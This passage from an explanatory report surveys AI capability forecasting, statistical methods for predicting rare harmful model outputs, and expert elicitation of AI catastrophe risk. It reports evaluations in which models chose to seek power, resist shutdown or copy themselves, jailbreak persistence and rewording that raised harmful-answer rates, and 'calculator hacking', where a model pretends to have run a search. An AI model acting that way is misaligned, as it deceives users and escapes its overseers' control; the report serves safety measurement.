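Epoch AI estimates that the index has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By the rule of thumb, 14 points a year means 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's figure for the period since 2023. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule comes from comparing the two measures on the same models.

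The models of November 2026 were ahead of that trend. In August, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had put the frontier at 161 points and the pace at 15 points a year. At that pace, the frontier would have reached about 165 by mid-November. In November, Epoch AI scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, nine points or about seven months of progress above that projection, and found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it. Some of the lead could be measurement error, since the index gets less precise as models approach the top of the available tests. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simplified version of the index, in which a model's value is accurate to within about 0.75 points if its score on one benchmark falls in the informative range, but only to within about 4 points if it scores 95%.

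The evidence of acceleration is stronger inside Anthropic, where METR studied the company's research for 11 weeks. On Anthropic's internal version of the index, its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The yearly gain rose from about 15 points to about 29. But 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the questions. Anthropic was also catching up with its rivals for part of this time, which a company can do without the frontier moving any faster.

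A single scale also can't reliably compare people with models. Most people do almost perfectly on certain abstract puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four scales because no single number can put both groups in the right order on both tests. A forecaster therefore can't use a single scale to determine when AI will match people at some job.

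### Biological Anchors

To forecast such a date, one can estimate how much compute a human-level AI would need and how fast developers are approaching that amount. Ajeya Cotra did this in 2020 in a report called Biological Anchors, for years the most influential forecast of its kind. Cotra made several guesses at the compute required, based for instance on the computing capacity of the human brain, and combined them in a weighted average. The next step was to project effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently the training methods use it. If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, then

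years to wait = log(compute needed / effective compute now) / log(yearly growth factor)

Astral Codex Ten's blog retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits Cotra's report with correctly assuming that more compute would drive most of the progress after 2020, when many experts disagreed. It also finds that the report's forecasts of how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper were close. But the report's central date for human-level AI was in the 2050s, about twenty years later than the retrospective considers plausible. Nobody can check that date yet, so the error is judged against newer forecasts.

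The inputs to Cotra's forecast can be checked, however, and the least accurate was the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that better methods would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but according to Epoch AI, efficiency tripled each year. Cotra also left out the growing length of training runs. With that included, compute grew 3.6-fold a year, and effective compute, which also counts the efficiency gains, grew nearly 11-fold a year.

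The assumed rate of efficiency improvement has a large effect on the forecast date. Suppose human-level AI needs a trillion times the effective compute available today. If effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, reaching that level takes about 12 years. If efficiency improves by only 30% a year and everything else stays the same, the growth factor is 4.7 and it takes 18 years.

Cotra's figure came mainly from a study of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match AlexNet, an early image-recognition model, fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. Efficiency therefore rose by nearly 70% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for human-level AI, because researchers can't directly optimise the training of a system that nobody has built. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where more inefficiency remains, than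 on easy ones like matching AlexNet. Cotra had acknowledged in the report that this estimate was its least-researched component.

The same kind of calculation can give very different dates when forecasters choose different inputs. Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, took a similar model from Epoch AI and replaced some of its inputs with forecasts that experts and superforecasters made in a 2022 tournament. The model estimates when AI will make the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. The median date was 2036 with Epoch's inputs, 2052 with the experts' and 2065 with the superforecasters'. Expected growth in spending made the most difference, followed closely by algorithmic progress. Epoch's range for spending growth was 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters' was 6% to 11%.

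Even so, when asked directly, the superforecasters put the chance of such growth by 2070 at 3.75%, far below the 53% that the model produced from their own inputs. Their disagreement with Epoch was therefore mostly about whether enough compute would bring about such an economy at all, a question that better data on chips and spending can't settle.

### Feedback from AI research

Cotra's calculation assumes that the pace of algorithmic progress does not depend on how capable AI systems are. But if AI systems do part of the research, better models should speed up the development of still better ones. Tom Davidson added this effect to Cotra's approach in 2023, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has since built a more detailed model of this feedback.

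AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) uses METR's time-horizon trend instead of a comparison with the brain. The forecaster guesses what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's entire coding staff, and the model calculates how much effective compute that requires. Growth in effective compute can slow when chips, investment or energy run short. It can also speed up as more capable AI does more of the coding and chooses better experiments. Training methods then improve faster, which increases effective compute and makes the AI more capable again.

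The model has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, but the company still has limited chips for experiments, so ten times as much coding yields much less than ten times the progress. In the second, AI gets better at what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. This stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher that can replace all the human researchers. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers. Progress then accelerates only if research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, and otherwise slows until more compute is available.

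The group runs the model many times with values drawn from a range for each parameter. Some ranges come from data, and the group acknowledges that others are intuitive guesses. In December 2025, the model's median date for automated coding was late 2030 with the parameters of Eli Lifland, a member of the group. Lifland moved it to mid-2032 to allow for the model's mistakes and a possible shortage of data, and gave an 80% range from 2027 to 2085.

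AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) soon lowered one of these guesses, the time horizon required for automated coding, from three years to one. This removes 1.6 doublings, which at four months each brings the date forward by about half a year without any new progress in AI. By August the group doubted that any finite horizon corresponded to full automation, and it gave most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, another member, estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and that full automation corresponded to a speed-up of 20. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

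This calculation is sensitive to the present speed-up, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound was 1.04, based on a METR experiment. Starting from 1.04, the gain would need nearly nine doublings, which would take 44 months instead of 21.

METR's findings at Anthropic then prompted a much larger revision. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the company's acceleration by October 2026. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the ratio of 1.9, so AI would be making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even the most aggressive version of the August model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Lifland's earlier median was around 2030.

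They estimated that date in several ways. The model runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up gave a median of February 2027. Those that also matched an estimated 1.2-fold speed-up in May gave a later date because they implied slower growth. A simple extrapolation of employees' reported productivity gains gave mid-2028. All these estimates depend on uncertain figures for how much AI already helps. If Anthropic's progress had sped up only 1.1-fold, the bottom of METR's wider range, AI would account for a speed-up of about 1.08-fold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), agrees with the direction of the revision but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

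### Benchmark tasks and real work

Most of these forecasts rely at some point on benchmarks, and benchmark tasks are cleaner than real work. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear goals and involve no colleagues or rivals, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. METR compares its two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours, since an employee who already knew the project might need far less time. Witkin concludes in *Against the METR graph* that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. Even in ordinary programming, human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written code changes that had passed one popular benchmark's automatic tests, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

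In November 2026 the writer Ramez Naam compared extrapolated time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own researchers' use of AI. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index and METR's data were roughly six hours for the Google comparison and nine hours for the OpenAI one, or 41 and 33 times as long as Naam's estimates.

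A constant 33-fold gap would delay the forecasts without overturning them. It equals about five doublings, which would take 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or about three years if it doubles every seven. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, based on OpenAI's 80% horizon growing much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

OpenAI's data suggest that the 50% horizon grew much faster than the 80% horizon. *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that between March and October the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If success falls with task length along a curve like METR's, the 50% horizon was about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about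 13 minutes to 16. This rough calculation uses only two points on each curve, but it suggests that Naam and the trend forecasters could both be right, with agents improving on long tasks at roughly the benchmark pace while remaining unreliable on short ones.

Changes in the mix of tasks could also hide progress. OpenAI had noted in September that researchers were handing over longer and higher-level tasks as the agents improved. If researchers handed over only the easier tasks of a given length in March and had added harder ones of the same length by October, the success rate would understate the agents' improvement. But the same report found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. In November's figures, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing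 the code that runs finished models for users.

Kwa and colleagues at METR rated their tasks on 16 features that make work messy. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, emptysqua.re's review of their paper, reports that models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. The similar rate supports extrapolating the trend, but the worse performance is a reason to distrust its absolute level. METR later found that models' performance dropped substantially when it judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

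In July 2026 METR tried a measure closer to real research, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. It compares what people and AI agents spend to achieve the same improvement, including wages, computing for experiments and the cost of running the AI. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which people and AI agents are equally good value. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people had spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models each had up to $10,000 to improve on a highly optimised entry. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%.

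METR used benchmark scores to measure the acceleration it found at Anthropic, so the finding doesn't answer Naam's objection. Employees' estimates also suggest acceleration, with users of Anthropic's best internal model reporting that they were about 12 times as productive on average. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and Naam complains that Anthropic had METR remove the most compelling evidence from the public version of METR's report. OpenAI has published monthly success rates, so outsiders can at least check whether its agents are becoming more reliable on ordinary research tasks.

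## Predicting rare harmful behaviour from small tests

A forecast of what a model can do does not predict how often it will do something harmful once many people use it. An ordinary test reveals little about rare failures. Suppose a developer sends a model 1,000 queries and gets no harmful answers. The true rate of harmful answers could still be 3 in 1,000, because a test of that size would miss harmful answers that common about 5% of the time. At that rate, a million queries a day would produce 3,000 harmful answers.

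Even much larger tests can miss rarer failures. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), Schwarzer and Niekum imagine a model that wrongly complies with one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts from users would contain about a hundred.

### Elicitation probability and its tail

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each test query by measuring how likely it is to cause a failure. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour being tested for. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 is far more dangerous than one with a probability of 1 in a billion,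 but a single try of either would almost certainly show no harmful behaviour.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that small elicitation probabilities are common. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the model always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, at least one answer was harmful for 74% of the requests.

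Much of the risk in deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. To predict how high these will go, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. In the Gumbel pattern, each fixed step up in score divides the share of cases above it by the same factor. Jones and colleagues assume this pattern for the score

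ψ = −ln(−ln p)

where p is the elicitation probability. The two logarithms spread out very small probabilities, and they ensure that a forecast of p can never exceed 1. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for the highest scores

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds:

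Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

The forecast of the highest elicitation probability among n queries is e^(−e^(−Q(n))). The case for a Gumbel tail rests partly on an analogy with scaling laws. Drawing more queries and keeping the most dangerous one resembles optimisation, and the logarithm of a model's loss falls steadily as developers optimise the model for longer.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 1,000,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. A line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.52. For 100,000 queries, Q is −1.41 and the forecast is 1.7%. A shortcut is to count the zeros in the odds. They fall by a third, from six (1 in 1,000,000) to four (1 in 10,000), when the number of queries grows tenfold from 100 to 1,000, and the line implies that they fall by a third again with every further tenfold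 increase.

| Queries | Highest elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The same line also gives the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers every query once. For 100,000 queries it is about 12%, compared with 1.7% from the worst query alone, because the many less dangerous queries add to it. In the original test of 1,000 queries, the chance of seeing a harmful answer was about 1 in 750. At a million queries a day, the model would give one or two harmful answers daily.

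### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two groups of behaviours. For misuse, they had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 pieces of dangerous chemical or biological information. They measured how likely four models were to reveal the information: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models behind them. For misaligned actions, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one of two options was to seek power, resist being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the standing instructions a business might give the model, again in about 100,000 versions.

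They made forecasts from tests of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from samples of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, up to 900 times as large. The baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. In the table below, an average error of 1 means that a forecast was typically ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Tail method | Log-normal baseline |
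|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: share of instructions above 50% | 1.0 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but the errors varied widely. For the highest misuse probability, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, so the other 28% must have been wrong by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. A developer who makes one forecast can't tell which group it belongs to, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the tail method produced them in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

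Most of the misuse results also use a stand-in for harm, the probability of one particular harmful sentence. This takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. As a check, the researchers drew 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. The forecasts predicted 75% of the cases in which a query with an elicitation probability above 50% appeared only in the larger sample.

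Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, since that lengthens it only slightly on the graph. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, twice the three covered by their longest test.

### Measuring small probabilities directly

Angell and colleagues replace the stand-in with a direct estimate of how likely a harmful answer is. They first make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity as it runs. They then draw answers from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by

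probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

If half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from that version as from the original, the estimate for the original is 0.5 / 1,000, or 1 in 2,000. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than simple repetition. It requires access to the model's weights, and the researchers tried it only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering.

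They also used their estimates to forecast the worst case among unseen queries, and the forecasts were close. But this was an easy test of extrapolation. They split 7,725 queries at random into 30% for testing and 70% for deployment, so the deployment set was little more than twice as large as the test set. All the queries were rewordings of the same 309 requests, so almost every request in the deployment set had also appeared in the test set.

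People without access to a model's weights can estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. They first find a level of severity that, say, one prompt in ten exceeds. They then search prompts like the ones that exceeded it for a higher level that one in ten of them exceeds, and so on. Three stages reach a one-in-1,000 event. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. Their prompts are artificial strings of words, however, and they warn against reading the results as rates in actual use.

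The best estimator also depends on which errors matter more. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), Parulekar and Liu estimated the probability of particular outputs as rare as 1 in a billion, in very small models. Methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero. A method that tended to overestimate scored better when underestimates were penalised heavily, as they might be in a cautious safety audit, but usually scored worse when both errors were penalised equally.

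### When users differ from the test sample

The tail method assumes that test queries and users' queries come from the same distribution. Even when they do, a small test can miss a rare kind of query. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that works unusually well. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. If the test contains none, the fitted line describes only the ordinary queries, and the forecast is too low even if the line fits the test data well.

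Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chats. They forecast a mild behaviour, starting the answer with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the prediction. The tests had only 44 prompts, fewer than half as many as the smallest test that Jones and colleagues used. On some other measures from the same collection, such as the length of the answer, forecasts were too high on average, so a developer can't correct for the error by always adding the same margin.

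Schwarzer and Niekum propose instead to train the model until its worst failures fall on the line. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 and 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version that left the model almost unchanged cut the error by a factor of 3.2. They haven't tried this on models above 8 billion parameters. Training against a risk score can also lower the score without making the model safer.

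Users who adapt are a harder problem, because they move towards requests that get harmful answers. Even slight changes of wording can make such answers much more likely. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to get round the safeguards. For one request, Phi-4, a Microsoft model, had about a 1 in a million chance of giving a harmful answer, and the most effective rewording raised that to 19%.

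Persistence alone is easier to forecast. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the share of harmful requests, A(N), that an attacker gets through within N tries each:

1 − A(N) ≈ (1 − A(n)) × (n/N)^α

Here n is the number of tries in the test, and α depends on how vulnerability varies between requests. If 60% of requests succeed within 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 84% will succeed within 1,000. Predictions for 1,000 tries based on 100 had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. An attack that succeeds less often than another on a single try can succeed more often after a dozen or so. But the formula treats every try as independent, with a fixed chance of success for each request, and an attacker who learns from each refusal will succeed more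 often than it predicts. The fitted values also apply only to the kind of requests in the test.

### Forecasting from real conversations

A developer with an earlier model in use can make the test sample more realistic by drawing on that model's conversations with users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They removed identifying details from the conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. They used the share of replies that showed a given misbehaviour as their forecast for the new model. These conversations also look much less like tests to a model than conventional evaluations do.

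After release, the researchers measured the same behaviours in real use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the outcomes. Across three releases, forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. When a rate changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation did better than this assumption mainly where rates had changed substantially, which are the cases a developer most needs to know about. It did better in 8 of 11 such cases.

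The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, or 21 times as many. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated and real computing environments. Without those differences, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering could make the forecasts more accurate.

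Realistic test environments are much harder to build for long tasks. An elicitation probability describes one query and one answer, but an AI agent working on a program may take hundreds of actions, each changing the files and systems the next one depends on. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate those systems' responses, and gave it access to the original records and a copy of the code. A model shown one real and one simulated record then did no better than chance at picking the real one. When the simulator lacked the records and code, that model chose the simulated record only 12% of the time.

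Even when the conversations are realistic, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, much as importance sampling does with answers. That would still miss failures that arise only from abilities or tools that the new model has and the old one lacked.

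## Drawing probabilities from experts

Scaling laws, trend lines and small tests all start from measurements, but for some of the most important questions there are none. Nobody can run an experiment to find out whether a criminal gang with a capable model would succeed in shutting down a regional hospital, or whether AI will cause a global catastrophe this century, and there is no series of past cases to extrapolate from. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) point out in *Scalable Delphi* that even an observed case is consistent with many underlying probabilities. If one attack on a hospital succeeds, the chance of success could have been 20% or 90%. Risk analysts therefore ask people who know the subject to estimate the probabilities, a practice called expert elicitation.

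### Ways of asking

The simplest procedure is a one-off survey, in which researchers send the same questions to many experts and publish a summary of the answers. It is cheap and can reach thousands of people. But respondents work alone and often quickly, and people with strong views may be more likely to reply. Two experts may also give different numbers only because they understood the question differently.

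Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. It adds rounds of anonymous feedback to the collection of expert estimates. The experts read the same briefing material and independently give probabilities with written reasons. A facilitator removes the names and sends everyone a summary of the estimates and the arguments for the high and low ones. The experts can then revise their estimates, and the cycle repeats until the answers settle. Anonymity makes it harder for participants to defer to the most senior person in the group. According to Lorenz and Fritz, three rounds typically take three to four months, and each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. For a 1990 risk assessment of five American nuclear plants, several hundred experts spent years estimating hundreds of quantities.

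The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) lets the experts talk to each other. Each expert first investigates the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies within the range. The experts then see everyone's answers without names and discuss them with a facilitator, who helps them clear up ambiguities and compare evidence but doesn't press them to agree. Afterwards each expert makes a second estimate in private, and an analyst aggregates these second estimates.

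Because the experts choose their own confidence levels, the analyst has to convert their ranges to a common level before comparing them. Suppose an expert's best guess is 20%, and the expert is 50% confident that the true value lies between 10% and 40%. To get an 80% range, the analyst uses a rough rule and multiplies each end's distance from the best guess by 80/50, which gives 4% to 52%.

In a forecasting tournament, participants answer many questions that will have definite answers by a set date. The organisers score the forecasts, for instance with the Brier score, to identify the most accurate participants, known as superforecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did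 60 days ahead. Organisers can't yet score forecasts for 2100, so a tournament gives only indirect evidence about who is right on such questions.

A repeated panel surveys the same people at regular intervals, so researchers can tell whether answers changed because panellists changed their minds or because different people replied. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first round that repeated an earlier question, which was how AI will affect society by 2040.

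### Combining the answers

Suppose five experts put the chance of an accident at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. The mean and the median are both 3%. If the last expert says 60% instead of 5%, the mean rises to 14%, while the median stays at 3%.

The median is the safer choice if the 60% is a slip or a misreading. If each of the five experts is equally likely to be right, the mean is the probability to act on, because a one-in-five chance that the risk is 60% contributes 12 percentage points by itself. A compromise is to convert the probabilities to odds and take the geometric mean, which gives 5% here. For rare catastrophes, where experts' answers often differ by factors of a hundred, the choice of average can change the result more than another round of questions would.

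Analysts can also give more weight to experts with better records. In Roger Cooke's method, experts first give ranges for quantities in their field that the analyst already knows. They get more weight if the truth falls inside their ranges about as often as it should and if the ranges are narrow enough to be useful. If the expert who said 60% in the example earns 40% of the total weight and the others share the rest equally, the combined forecast is 25.5%. If that expert earns only 5% of the weight, the forecast is 5.4%. Test questions that resemble AI catastrophes are hard to find, and a good record of forecasting next month's interest rates may be little evidence of good judgement about the year 2100.

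### What experts expect

The ninth wave of LEAP, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered catastrophic risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) counts an event as a catastrophe if it kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, or about 800 million people today. Panellists gave the probability that AI would cause one under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

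| AI-caused catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median forecast is about twelve times as high for 2030 if progress is rapid, and about five times as high for the later dates. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI.

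The panel considered smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Panellists most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it occurs, will happen by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two medians gives a rough overall chance of 16% by 2031.

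The Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gave figures that look far more alarming. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk but estimated severity only for those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risk. In the later rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous reasons given for them.

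The panel's mean probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if nothing changes. With pragmatic efforts, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 were still at 5% or more. Four of the five risks rated most severe were:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
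| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Much of the difference from LEAP comes from the definition of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. LEAP's definition requires about 800 times as many deaths.

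Some of the gap remains even after allowing for that. LEAP's smaller disaster requires only 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, from any use of AI, and its experts' answers imply a chance of about 16% by 2031. The Delphi panel gave a higher probability to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone. One reason is that Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very high answers can raise, while LEAP reports medians. Their experts could also count losses that build up over five years, whereas LEAP asked about an event. The choice of experts may also have mattered. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

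The 24 probabilities can't be added up either, because the categories overlap and one catastrophe could make others more likely. The same engineered pathogen, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. After three rounds of feedback, the experts' estimates of expected harm clustered around the middle of the scale, but they still differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe.

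### Why experts disagree

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people with opposing views to find the source of such differences, a method called adversarial collaboration. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 concerned experts and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation does not recover.

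The median forecast fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. The debate was only partly responsible for the small fall among the concerned. Three of the six who lowered their forecasts said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

Lack of effort or understanding doesn't seem to explain the result. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. So the researchers looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds, and focused on those that would be answered by 2030. For example, someone whose forecast is 25% might give some event a 20% chance, and expect to move to 6.2% if it happens and to 29.7% if it does not. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible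 forecasts must average to the present one: 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. At least half of each group had a crux about as informative as this or better.

However, a crux that changes both sides' forecasts does not necessarily bring them closer together. The most effective crux for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would become more worried if the group found these abilities, while the concerned would worry less if it didn't. But for a typical pair of opponents, the expected reduction was only 1.2 percentage points, from a gap of 22.7.

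The two sides disagree less about AI's future capabilities than about their consequences. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The groups gave similar chances of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, with the concerned group at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

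The two groups reached these dates from different starting points. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. Concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. More evidence about this year's models won't easily settle which starting point is better.

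When opinion divides this sharply, a panel's median can depend on who happens to be on it. Suppose everyone in each camp gave that camp's final median. A panel of 12 sceptics and 10 concerned experts would have a median of 0.12%, while a panel of 10 sceptics and 12 concerned experts would have a median of 20%. The mean would move only from about 9% to 11%. A decision-maker needs to see both clusters of answers, which are much more informative than a single figure. The practical disagreement may be smaller than the numerical one, since many sceptics thought their own forecasts worryingly high, and one remarked that even a 1% risk was high.

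### How wording changes the answers

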